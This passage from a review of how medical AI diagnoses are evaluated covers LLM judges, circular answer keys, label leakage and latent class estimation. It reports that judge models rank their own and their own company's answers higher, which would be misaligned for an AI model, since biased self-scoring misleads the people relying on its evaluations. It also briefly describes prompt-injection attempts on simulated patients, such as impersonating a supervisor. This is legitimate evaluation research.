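A judge that accepted every diagnosis would have agreed with the physician in perhaps 80% of cases, because most of the diagnoses in the study were correct. The judge's actual agreement of 96.5% is well above that. Ferber and colleagues did not report how many wrong diagnoses the judge accepted and how many correct ones it rejected, which would have been more informative.

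Ferber and colleagues also checked whether the judge favoured MIRA, using 37 patients who each had one diagnosis from MIRA and one from a physician. They found no sign of bias (McNemar's test, p = 1.00), but they acknowledge that the comparison had little power. The test uses only the patients for whom the judge was wrong about one diagnosis and right about the other. To reach significance, it needs at least six such patients, with the errors all on MIRA's diagnoses or all on the physicians'. A judge that is wrong 3.5% of the time would make only two or three errors on 74 diagnoses.

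The overall error rate is more reassuring. MIRA's lead over the board-certified physicians was almost 10 percentage points. If the judge was wrong about 3.5% of the diagnoses on each side, and every error favoured MIRA, the errors would account for seven of those points. But with only 200 checked cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 7%, and errors that all favoured MIRA could then explain the whole lead. It is unlikely, however, that every error favoured MIRA.

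### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge model's preference for its own answers is called *self-preference*. It is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. They had eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions that US physicians had asked during their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question from best (1) to worst (8), without seeing who wrote them. The main measure is:

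self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model's own judge

On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight models favoured their own answers, but by very different amounts. The average ranks in this table are derived from the published results.

| Model that wrote the answer | Rank from other judges | Rank from itself | Self-preference |
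|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.67 | 1.73 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.65 | 1.43 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.01 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.03 | 6.71 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above 99.4% of its competitors, but much of this was deserved, since the other judges usually ranked it near the top too. GPT-5.6 Sol usually ranked its own answers first or second, although the other judges rated them about average. This matters because OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical benchmarks, according to a review that Ansari and colleagues cite.

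Hiding the authors' names is not enough to prevent self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for 200 of the questions, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. The judges may be responding to a style or medical views similar to those in their own answers.

Having a model's answers judged by another model from the same company may not prevent favouritism. On average, judges ranked answers from their own company's two models 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. However, this average includes each model's rankings of its own answers, so it doesn't show how much a model favours its company's other model.

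Judges also tend to prefer long answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, though longer answers may also have been more complete. Ansari and colleagues cite a more worrying experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, in which some judges still gave long answers high scores after the researchers paired those answers with unrelated questions.

Ansari and colleagues' study shows that the judges disagree in ways that favor their own answers, but it can't show how far each judge's rankings are from a clinician's because no physicians have ranked the answers yet.

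#### Leniency and self-preference

*CLExEval* reports that HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model, scored itself 0.096 higher than other models scored it, and GPT-4o-mini scored itself 0.051 higher. A model that scores every model leniently will also score itself leniently, so these gaps could come from self-preference, general leniency or both.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) separated judges' general leniency from their preference for their own company's model. Afrasyab, a physician, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models respond. Four judges, from the same four companies as the models, then decided whether each response dealt appropriately with the missing information. Even after an adjustment for leniency, judges rated their own company's model more favourably. Leaving out the judge from the same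 company changed which model seemed safest. The evidence is limited because four judges can be matched with four models in only 24 ways, so the p-value of 0.04 is the lowest this test can give.

The judges also seemed lenient compared with clinicians, but this depended on the clinician. The four judges approved between 66% and 84% of a sample of 50 responses. One independent clinician approved 52%, and the other approved 70%.

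These studies asked judges for their opinion of an answer's quality. A judge that only has to match a diagnosis to a reference has less room for favouritism, and neither Ferber and colleagues, who checked such a judge on 37 patients, nor Fang and colleagues found any. In Fang and colleagues' check, the residents agreed with GPT-5-mini on 78.9% of ratings when it judged its own diagnoses and on 81.0% when it judged those of other models. But the check covered only ten of its own diagnoses, so a moderate bias could easily have been missed.

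### How to validate a judge

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy by having experts rate a sample of the same answers. The experts should not know which model wrote each answer or what the judge decided. At least two experts should rate each answer, so that researchers can compare how often the judge agrees with the experts to how often the experts agree with each other. In Fang and colleagues' study, the judge matched the residents on 80.7% of ratings, close to the 84.6% on which the residents matched each other.

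Researchers also need to decide in advance how to combine the experts' verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

A sample used to compare a judge with clinicians must contain enough wrong answers to test whether the judge detects them. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a system that writes reports on rare diseases, had a judge and clinicians check 30 outputs for invented content. Both passed all 30, but a judge that automatically passed every output would also have reached 100% agreement.

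Researchers can find more wrong answers by checking extra cases that the judge rejected, but they then have to weight the results. Suppose a judge accepts 900 of 1,000 diagnoses. Experts check 100 of the accepted diagnoses and find that 10 are wrong. They also check all 100 rejected diagnoses and find that 5 are right.

| | Right | Wrong | Share of wrong diagnoses that the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
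| Checked sample | 95 | 105 | 10 of 105 (10%) |
| All 1,000 diagnoses | 815 | 185 | 90 of 185 (49%) |

Each accepted diagnosis in the sample represents nine accepted diagnoses in the full set, so the 10 that are wrong represent 90. With this weighting, the judge accepts about half of all wrong diagnoses. Without it, the judge would appear to accept only one in ten.

Researchers should report errors in both directions, because a single agreement figure doesn't show how the judge changes a model's score:

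score = accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct diagnoses and 20% of wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time scores 80%, because the two kinds of error happen to cancel out. A model that is right 50% of the time scores 57.5%. The gap between the models shrinks from 30 percentage points to 22.5, but the better model is still ahead. Researchers can correct such scores statistically if experts also judge a sample of the diagnoses.

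If a judge does several tasks, researchers need these error rates for each one. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a judge separately for every criterion. It describes a comparison of five judges in which the best one reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. For a judge like Sarvari and Al-fagih's, physicians would have to check whether the diagnoses matched and whether the excluded codes were really impossible to infer.

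A validation should also measure the judge's error rates separately for each model. Suppose the same judge accepts 50% of the wrong answers from a third model, perhaps because the judge and that model were trained in similar ways. If the third model is right 76% of the time, its score is 0.76 × 95% + 0.24 × 50%, or 84%. It then ranks above the model that is right 80% of the time, and a validation that pooled all the models could miss that the judge accepts more of the third model's wrong answers.

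## Circular evaluation: when the model helps to write the answer key

An evaluation is *circular* when the reference answers depend on the model under evaluation, or on something that shares its errors. The model is then scored as correct for agreeing with itself. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel et al., 2025) gives an extreme example from search engine research. If researchers defined the relevant documents as the ten that the search program BM25 ranked highest, BM25 would get a perfect score, but nobody would take that as evidence that it works.

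In studies of predicted diagnoses, circularity is usually partial and harder to notice. It can arise in four ways.

| What researchers do | What happens to the score |
|---|---|
| Have the model propose the reference answers for a clinician to approve or edit | Wrong proposals that the clinician lets through count as correct |
| Keep only the proposals that the clinician confirms | Cases that the model got wrong drop out |
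| Review only the cases where the model and an existing label disagree | Errors that the model and the label share count as correct |
| Give the model a record that already contains the answer | The model can copy the answer instead of inferring it |

### Answers that the model proposes

Using a model's proposals as reference answers causes incorporation bias, just as when an expert panel relies on the model's answer.

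*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how large this effect can be. Crowdworkers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York, using 20 themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme went into the answer key if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others first saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, both now outdated.

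| Model scored | F1 against unaided workers | F1 against workers who saw its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' labels were the same in both columns. Only the answer key changed.

Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all see the same suggestions. All five workers agreed with only 8% of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions, but with 38% when the screen highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance. A researcher who saw only the second figure might think the task was clearer than it was.

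Clinicians reading charts may be harder to sway than crowdworkers sorting opinions into themes, so we can't use these figures to estimate how much a medical study's scores would be inflated. But some prescriptions are just as open to interpretation as those opinions. If a model proposes "seizures" as the reason the 74-year-old takes gabapentin, and the clinician approves it because nothing in her chart rules it out, a better model that infers nerve pain will be marked wrong. Dietz and colleagues quote the researcher Soboroff's warning that a language model used to write the answers becomes "a ceiling on performance".

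A model can be useful and still get an inflated score. Dietz and colleagues took search systems from a 2024 competition and re-sorted their results with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to rate how relevant a document is. The re-sorting improved the results according to human assessors' ratings. But when Umbrela also did the scoring, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, while they scored only 0.68 to 0.72 on the human ratings.

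### Keeping only the confirmed answers

A clinician who never makes a mistake can still produce a biased answer key. Suppose Model A proposes reasons for 100 prescriptions and is right about 70. The clinician confirms those 70, and the researchers discard the other 30. Model B is right about 80 of the 100 prescriptions, including 56 of the 70 in the answer key, as expected if the two models' errors are unrelated.

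| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the 70 confirmed prescriptions | 100% | 80% |
| Score on all 100 prescriptions | 70% | 80% |

The worse model scores better on the confirmed prescriptions. This bias comes entirely from the 30 missing prescriptions. Rechecking the answer key wouldn't reveal it, because every answer in the key is correct.

### Inferring the reasons for drugs in 20 hospital notes

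Albassam and colleagues had no annotated dataset for testing whether a language model could infer the reason for each drug, so they had GPT-3.5 Turbo propose diagnoses for 350 medications from MIMIC-IV notes. One clinical expert reviewed the proposals and confirmed 240 drug-diagnosis pairs from 20 notes. Albassam and colleagues then scored the same model against these pairs.

The paper doesn't say what happened to the other 110 medications. It also doesn't say whether the expert could write in a different diagnosis or only accept or reject the one proposed.

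Albassam and colleagues compared 18 settings of the model, varying the randomness of its answers and the length of the summary it read. They used 60% of the pairs to choose five settings to combine by majority vote, and tested the combination on the remaining 40%. The best single setting scored 66% on the test pairs and the majority vote scored 75%. Both scores use the 60% spelling rule described earlier.

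#### How circular the study was

The design is circular, because the evaluated model proposed the reference answers. The researchers may also have kept only the proposals that turned out to be right. But the scores show that the key didn't simply reproduce the model's answers. If it had, GPT-3.5 Turbo should have scored close to 100%, and its 18 settings scored between 58 and 66% on the test pairs. Several things could explain this:

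- The expert may have corrected many of the proposals. The key would then be more independent of the model than the short description suggests.
- The model may have had less information during the test. It read summaries of about 2,000 or 4,000 characters, while the original notes averaged about 6,400. If the proposals came from the full notes, some of the summaries may have left out the reason for a drug.
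- The spelling rule rejects many synonyms, so some correct answers may have counted as wrong.
- The model's answers vary between runs. This probably explains little by itself, because the least random setting scored 64%, about the same as the others.

If the spelling rule rejected many correct answers, the model's true accuracy is higher than 66%. If the 110 missing medications were ones that the model got wrong, it is lower. If the model failed on all 110 again, a score of 66% on the 240 pairs would become 45% on all 350 medications, and 75% would become 51%. But the 110 may have included items such as saline flushes, which don't treat any diagnosis and could reasonably be left out.

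Circularity could also have exaggerated the benefit of voting. A majority vote keeps a model's usual answers, which are also the ones it was most likely to propose for the key. In one published example of a successful vote, the reference answer for the anti-nausea drug ondansetron is "gastric distension". A clinician who recorded the reason for the prescription without seeing the model's suggestion might well have written "nausea". One example proves little, but a clinician's unaided answers for even 50 of the drugs would have shown whether this happened often.

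The answer key would be least suitable for comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with another model, because the other model would lose points wherever it disagreed with a doubtful proposal from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Albassam and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they list as a limitation.

#### How precise the 75% is

The test set contained about 96 pairs, so 75% means about 72 correct answers. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 66 to 84%. The best single setting got about 63 right, so voting got about nine more drugs right.

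This interval treats the 96 pairs as independent, but the 20 notes supplied an average of 12 pairs each. If the summary of one note leaves out a disease, the model may get several of that patient's drugs wrong. If the test set consisted of eight whole notes and answers about the same patient had a correlation of only 0.1, the interval would widen to about 62 to 88%.

The comparison favored single settings over voting in one respect, because Albassam and colleagues chose the best of 18 single settings after seeing the test results. The five settings in the vote each scored only 60 to 63%. Voting therefore probably brought the answers closer to this key, but it may not have brought them closer to the doctors' reasons.

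### Reviewing only the disagreements

Discrepancy analysis saves time because clinicians review only the cases where the model and an existing label differ. Suppose the model and the label agree on 800 of 1,000 items, and reviewers side with the model on 120 of the other 200. The researchers count all 800 agreements as correct and report an accuracy of 92%. If the model and the label are both wrong about 80 of those 800, the model's actual accuracy is 84%.

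| | Items | Counted as correct | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and label agree | 800 | 800 | 720 |
| They differ, and reviewers side with the model | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| They differ, and reviewers side with the label | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 920 (92%) | 840 (84%) |

The reviewers made no mistakes here. They never saw the 80 shared errors, which would include cases like the 74-year-old's atrial fibrillation.

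If the reviewers are right, reviewing disagreements can show which of two sources is more accurate and by how much, but not how accurate either one is. Here, the label was right on 80 of the disputed items and the model on 120, so the model is more accurate by 40 items in 1,000, or four percentage points. Errors that both make don't affect this difference, because they lower both scores equally.

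The error can be large even when disagreements are rare. The FDA's 220-person example has only nine disagreements, but resolving them would give an apparent sensitivity of 98%, when the true sensitivity is 86%.

Laboratories still differ in how they handle this. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes an investigation of 62 conflicting results, which left 34 unresolved, and reports that positive percent agreement rose to 95.3% afterwards. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also describes further tests of conflicting results but leaves them out of its performance figures, which avoids the inflation in the first study's score.

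The remedy is to review some of the agreements too. If clinicians check a random 100 of the 800 agreed items and find 10 errors, the best estimate is 80 errors among all 800, which gives the correct accuracy of 84%. The 95% confidence interval is about 78 to 88%, and narrowing it requires checking more of the agreed items. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe several versions of discrepancy analysis that sample agreed cases, but caution that researchers still need to establish whether they remove enough of the bias.

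### Billing codes that a language model has cleaned

Language models can also change an existing answer key. *Evidence-Grounded LLM Validation of MIMIC-IV ICD Labels* (Abu Dayeh, Jabeen and Beyan, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3 to check whether 10,000 discharge summaries supported each of their billing codes. The model quoted the evidence and sometimes suggested a better code. This produced one set of labels without the unsupported codes and another in which DeepSeek had also replaced some of the remaining codes.

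Abu Dayeh and colleagues then trained six older coding programs on each set of labels and tested each program against the same kind of labels it had learned from. All six had higher F1 scores with the unsupported codes removed. With the replacements, some programs scored higher than on the original codes and others scored lower. Abu Dayeh and colleagues conclude that existing coding programs perform better than earlier studies reported.

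This isn't directly circular, because DeepSeek wasn't one of the programs being tested. But the conclusion holds only if DeepSeek's judgements are right, and Abu Dayeh and colleagues leave checking a sample by hand to future work. Without that check, higher scores are weak evidence of a better key. Suppose a patient has ten codes and a program finds six of them. If DeepSeek removes three of the codes that the program missed, the program's sensitivity rises from 60% to 86%. The rise is the same whether the three codes were unsupported or DeepSeek overlooked the evidence for them. DeepSeek and the tested program read the same text, so they may well miss the same obscurely worded diagnoses.

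The rise in precision must have come from retraining, because removing codes from the key cannot raise the precision of unchanged predictions. It can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one but never the reverse. The programs may have learned better from cleaner labels, or they may have learned to imitate DeepSeek's choices about which codes to keep. Testing both the old and the retrained programs against codes that clinicians had checked would help to separate these explanations. Abu Dayeh and colleagues plan to test the programs trained on the original codes against the cleaned codes, which would at least separate the effect of the new key from the effect of retraining.

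DeepSeek also judged only the codes that the hospital had assigned, so the cleaned key still lacks any diseases that the coder left out. If researchers used this key to evaluate DeepSeek itself, the evaluation would be fully circular.

### When the input already contains the answer

In the examples so far, the model influenced the answer key. Information about the answer can also enter the model's input, which researchers call *label leakage*.

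*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how strong this effect can be in MIMIC-IV. They trained simple statistical models to predict whether patients would die in hospital, using only the billing codes from the same stay. The best model had a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.976. The codes that predicted death included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. The hospital finalizes these codes only after the patient has died or been discharged, so a doctor could not use such a model to predict a death in advance.

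Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 frequently cited studies that built prediction models from MIMIC data. Of the 92 that predicted something within the same hospital stay, 37 (40%) used that stay's billing codes as input, although the database's documentation explains where the codes come from. Using only the codes marked "present on admission" doesn't solve the problem, because coders add that mark after the stay too. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using only data that the hospital's computer had stored by the time of the prediction.

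#### Discharge summaries

Discharge summaries cause a subtler form of leakage. In *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding*, Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues (2025) gave language models the sections on main complaint, medical history, surgical history, laboratory results and imaging from each of 300 MIMIC-IV summaries. They withheld the section with the primary diagnosis and used that diagnosis as the answer. The best model, OpenAI's o3, matched the diagnosis in 90% of cases.

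Withholding the diagnosis section prevents the model from copying it. But the doctor who wrote the other four sections usually knew the diagnosis by then, and could choose which results to include and which symptoms to emphasize. If the 74-year-old's doctor mentions her cough and her chest X-ray but leaves out her sore knee, that selection points to pneumonia. The imaging section may also name the disease. The 90% is therefore better evidence that o3 can recognize a diagnosis in a finished summary than that it could diagnose a patient who has just arrived.

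Whether this matters depends on what the model is for. A researcher who wants to fill in the missing reasons for old prescriptions will have the discharge summaries, so the model can fairly use everything in them. But those summaries won't exist yet when a hospital uses the model in the emergency department.

#### The audit of MIRA's simulated patients

Ferber and colleagues faced this problem with MIRA because the simulated patients it questioned drew their answers from histories in discharge summaries. They replaced mentions of the diagnosis in the reports with blanks. They also instructed the simulated patients to ignore later findings and treatments, and to say they didn't know when asked about anything missing from their histories.

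A physician then read all 933 conversations, in which MIRA and two groups of physicians had each questioned the same 311 simulated patients. The physician looked for any point where a patient revealed a diagnosis or other conclusion that a real patient wouldn't yet have known, and found none (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.4%). Since the conversations involved only 311 different histories, it is safer to calculate the interval per patient, which gives 0 to about 1.2%. Ferber and colleagues also tried 880 times to trick the patients into revealing the diagnosis, for example by impersonating a supervisor or asking for a poem, and never succeeded.

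In 31 of the 933 conversations (3.3%), the patient mentioned earlier tests or another doctor's suspicion. Ferber and colleagues didn't count these as leaks, since real patients know such things when they arrive. Most of these conversations involved pancreatic cancer, which another hospital had sometimes already diagnosed.

This is a much more careful check than most studies make, but it covers only what the simulated patients said, not the imaging reports, which MIRA requested separately. The details included in a history can also still point towards a diagnosis. One physician did all the ratings, so nobody knows how often a second one would have disagreed. Ferber and colleagues also can't rule out that GPT-4o, the model behind MIRA, was trained on MIMIC-IV records, though they consider it unlikely because access to the database requires registration.

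The comparison with physicians is less vulnerable to hints in the histories, because MIRA and the physicians questioned the same simulated patients. But only MIRA would have had any advantage from training on MIMIC-IV.

### The case for machine-assisted labels

With a model's help, researchers can label more data, faster and at lower cost, according to Dietz and colleagues, who report that Microsoft uses OpenAI's models to assess search results for Bing. A model could propose a reason for every prescription in MIMIC-IV, which no panel of clinicians could do.

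The savings are less certain when a person still has to check every suggestion. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, unaided workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt, while workers with suggestions averaged 66 to 91 seconds, perhaps partly because they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. Suggestions might save time on a long hospital chart if the model points to the passage that supports its answer, but researchers would need to measure this.

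A study can keep much of the benefit of the model's help if it measures the bias. The most useful step is to have clinicians label a random subset without seeing the model's proposals. Suppose a model helped to write the key for 1,000 prescriptions and scores 88% against it. Other clinicians label 200 of these unaided, and on those 200 the model scores 88% against the assisted key but 76% against the unaided one. The 12-point difference suggests that the assisted key favours the model. Some of the difference may come from things the unaided clinicians overlooked, so another reviewer should check the answers that differ, and a sample of those that match, without knowing where each one came from.

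Researchers can also have a model other than the one being evaluated propose the answers. The evaluated model then has no direct influence on the key, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In Schroeder and colleagues' data, Llama's F1 was 0.44 against labels from unaided people and 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, although Llama had no part in writing either key. Using a second model therefore solves only part of the problem, and researchers still need the subset that people labeled unaided.

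*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of how language models handle clinical questions, combines several of these safeguards. GPT-5.4-nano scored the answers, and Claude Sonnet 5, from a different company, rescored some of them. Three physicians also rated answers without knowing which model had written them or what either judge had decided. The researchers chose extra cases, without looking at the judge's verdicts, to test how many problems it missed. They excluded one unreliable set of human ratings and documented the exclusion.

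Finally, researchers should keep the proposals that the clinician rejects and record why. The FDA recommends reporting how many subjects a study tested, analysed and left out. It also advises against discarding unclear results, and suggests calculating the scores twice, counting those results first one way and then the other. Keeping these cases could change the measured accuracy considerably. Suppose that, of Albassam and colleagues' 110 missing medications, the expert had found the correct reason for 60, could not tell for 30, and judged that the other 20 treated no diagnosis. Suppose also that the model got 180 of the 240 confirmed pairs right, but only 6 of the 60 corrected ones. Its accuracy would be 75% on the confirmed pairs and 62% on all 300 drugs with a known reason. If the 30 unclear drugs were included, it would be 56% if they all counted as wrong and 65% if they all counted as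 right.

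## Estimating accuracy with few or no expert labels

Suppose a study has no expert labels, but three sources each indicate whether every patient takes metoprolol for atrial fibrillation. Two are language models that read the discharge summary, and the third is a simple rule based on the heart rhythms that nurses charted. Kappa would summarize how much the three agree without showing which is right. Under certain assumptions, though, we can work out each source's accuracy from the pattern of agreement alone.

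### Working out accuracy from agreement

Statisticians do this with *latent class models*. The "latent class" is the true answer, which exists but which nobody has observed.

Three yes-or-no sources can produce eight patterns of answers, from yes-yes-yes to no-no-no. The shares of patients with each pattern add up to 100%, so seven of them determine the eighth. There are also seven unknowns: the share of patients who take the drug for atrial fibrillation, and the sensitivity and specificity of each source. If the sources' errors are conditionally independent, the researcher can write the seven shares as formulas in the seven unknowns and solve for the unknowns, but two sources give too little information to do this.

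| Sources and patients | Observable shares | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources, one group of patients | 3 | 5 |
| Three sources, one group | 7 | 7 |
| Two sources, two groups | 6 | 6 |
| Four sources, one group | 15 | 9 |

Hui and Walter (1980) showed how to estimate the accuracy of two sources using two groups of patients, without expert labels. The groups must differ in how common the condition is, and each source must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups. The second requirement is doubtful if one group is in intensive care and the other is on an ordinary ward, because sensitivity and specificity change with how patients present.

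The arithmetic is simple if each source is right equally often for patients who take the drug for atrial fibrillation and for those who don't. Let *g* be twice the agreement between two sources minus one, and let *d* be twice a source's accuracy minus one. For independent sources A, B and C:

*d*² for source A = *g* for A and B × *g* for A and C ÷ *g* for B and C

Suppose the two language models agree on 68% of patients, and each agrees with the rhythm rule on 74%. The values of *g* are 0.36, 0.48 and 0.48. For each model, *d*² is 0.36 × 0.48 ÷ 0.48 = 0.36, so *d* is 0.6 and the accuracy is 80%. For the rule, *d*² is 0.48 × 0.48 ÷ 0.36 = 0.64, so *d* is 0.8 and the accuracy is 90%. Accuracies of 20%, 20% and 10% would produce the same agreement rates, so the researcher also has to assume that the sources are better than chance.

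Dawid and Skene (1979) devised a more general procedure for any number of sources and possible answers. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Take the majority answer for each patient as the provisional truth.
2. Calculate each source's error rates against the provisional truth.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for each patient, so that more accurate sources count for more.
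4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The result includes a probability for every patient. For example, assume that half of all the patients take metoprolol for atrial fibrillation, each model is right 80% of the time, and the rule is right 90% of the time. If both models predict yes for a patient and the rule gives no, the relative weights are 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.064 for yes and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.036 for no, so the probability that yes is right is 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.036) = 64%.

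Researchers sometimes use the procedure with too few sources. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it to labels from only two language models. Labels from two sources aren't enough to estimate each source's error rate, but the study also used 400 human labels to set the starting values. Its estimates therefore depend heavily on those human labels and on its prior assumption that the models were usually right.

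### When two models share a mistake

Now suppose each of the two language models is still right for 80% of patients, but they often make the same mistake, perhaps because both rely on a false statement in the summary. Both are wrong for 15% of patients, compared with 4% if their mistakes were unrelated. The rule's mistakes are still unrelated to theirs.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
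|---|---|---|
| The two models agree | 68% | 90% |
| Each model agrees with the rule | 74% | 74% |
| Estimated accuracy of each model | 80% | 95% |
| True accuracy of each model | 80% | 80% |
| Estimated accuracy of the rule | 90% | 77% |
| True accuracy of the rule | 90% | 90% |

The calculation treats the models' extra agreement as evidence that both are accurate, and the rule's disagreement with them as evidence against the rule, so it reverses the accuracy ranking. When both models predict the diagnosis and the rule does not, the estimated chance that the patient has it rises to 99%, but the true chance is 36%.

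If half the patients take the drug for atrial fibrillation, the false estimates also reproduce exactly the share of patients with each of the eight patterns, so no statistical test on these data could show that they are wrong.

Researchers can add a term for shared mistakes to the calculation, but with three sources there are then eight unknowns and only seven shares to estimate them from. A fourth source adds more shares than unknowns, but the estimates may still depend on what the model assumes about shared errors. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which latent class models with different assumptions about these errors all fitted the data well but gave different sensitivities and specificities. Bayesian versions use outside information, such as expert opinion or earlier studies of a source's accuracy. This can narrow the choice among estimates, but nobody has measured the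 accuracy of most sources for a question like why a doctor prescribed metoprolol.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption of independence because language models share training data, benchmarks and alignment methods. Without that assumption, the data determine only a range of possible accuracies, which may be wide.

The latent class also may not represent the diagnosis. The calculation divides the patients into groups within which the sources' answers are unrelated. If all the sources relied on the discharge summary, it might separate patients whose summaries mention atrial fibrillation from those whose summaries don't. The 74-year-old would then be in the first group, although her doctor prescribed metoprolol for high blood pressure.

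### How often models make the same mistakes

Several recent studies measured shared errors on questions with known answers, though none used diagnoses from hospital records. All of them found far more overlap than independent errors would produce.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The study converts the average correlation between the models' errors, 0.391, into a number of effective votes:

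effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine judges together therefore provided about as much information as two independent ones.

Polling more models can lower accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this overlap is inevitable when there are only a few options, and models can make a wider range of mistakes on an open question about a diagnosis.

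Models' errors also overlap outside multiple choice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among human forecasters.

Choosing models from different companies only partly prevents shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models had more similar errors. Mistakes in the answer keys are one possible reason, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as making the same error. But if the pattern is real, latent class estimates based on several language models may become less reliable as the models improve.

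A researcher would do better to combine sources that use different evidence, such as a model applied to the notes and a rule applied to the charted heart rhythm. Billing codes are less suitable as a second source because coders also read the notes.

### Consistency as a sign of accuracy

Researchers can also ask one model the same question several times and measure how often it gives the same answer (*self-consistency*), or ask several models and measure how often they agree (*cross-model agreement*). A model may have to guess why a patient takes gabapentin, answering "seizures" in three runs and "nerve pain" in two, but for metformin it will probably answer "type 2 diabetes" every time.

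Inconsistent answers are a good reason for doubt, since at most one of two conflicting answers can be right. Consistent answers are harder to interpret. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that judges who all agree get a disagreement score of zero whether they are right or wrong. A model that reads the 74-year-old's discharge summary would probably answer "atrial fibrillation" for metoprolol in every run.

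#### Six substitutes for expert labels

*CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) tested whether label-free scores could predict how well models would match expert annotations. The models had to use a lung cancer patient's notes to work through a treatment guideline and name the recommended next step, which is a different skill from diagnosis. Thirteen oncologists annotated 121 patients' notes. The researchers scored eight model configurations, including GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, against these annotations and compared the results with six label-free scores.

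Two of the substitutes used patient notes that a language model invented to fit a chosen path through the guideline. The other four used real notes, with the models' own repeated answers as the answer key. Two of these measured self-consistency and two measured agreement between models, comparing either the whole path or the final treatment.

| Substitute | Rank correlation with expert scores | Typical error in the score |
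|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency on the final treatment | 0.88 | 8 points |
| Invented notes, written freely | 0.86 | 11 points |
| Invented notes, built from structured fields | 0.90 | 43 points |

The last row shows that a substitute can rank models well and still be useless for estimating their accuracy.

The self-consistency score comes close to circular evaluation. Each model answered ten times per patient, and its most common answer served as the answer key. Any patient with less than 90% agreement counted as an error, so the score is in effect the share of patients for whom the model gave the same answer at least nine times. It worked here because most of the models were more consistent when they were right.

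An error of 8 points is also large compared with the differences between most of these models. Seven of the eight configurations chose the oncologists' treatment for 30 to 36% of patients, and Llama 3.3 chose it for 11%, so the method could distinguish the seven from Llama 3.3 more reliably than from each other.

The correlation between consistency and accuracy varied greatly by model. For the final treatment, it was 0.94 for GPT-5 at medium effort but only 0.13 for DeepSeek-R1. For the whole path, it was −0.65 for DeepSeek-R1, whose more consistent answers tended to be less accurate. Unell and colleagues could measure these correlations only because they had the oncologists' annotations, so a researcher with no labels can't tell whether a model's more consistent answers are also more accurate.

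#### Five runs on the same hospital patient

In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) tested consistency on diagnoses from MIMIC-IV. They adapted the MIRA agent to run on a hospital's own computers and gave it 551 emergency cases covering seven diseases. The agent worked through each case five times, starting over each time with questioning the simulated patient and ordering tests. A program measured how similar the five final diagnoses were in meaning, on a scale up to 1.

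Consistency distinguished correct from incorrect diagnoses with an AUROC of 0.860, where 0.5 is chance level. The probability the model assigned to its own words did worse, at 0.747.

| Consistency | Cases | Wrong diagnoses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
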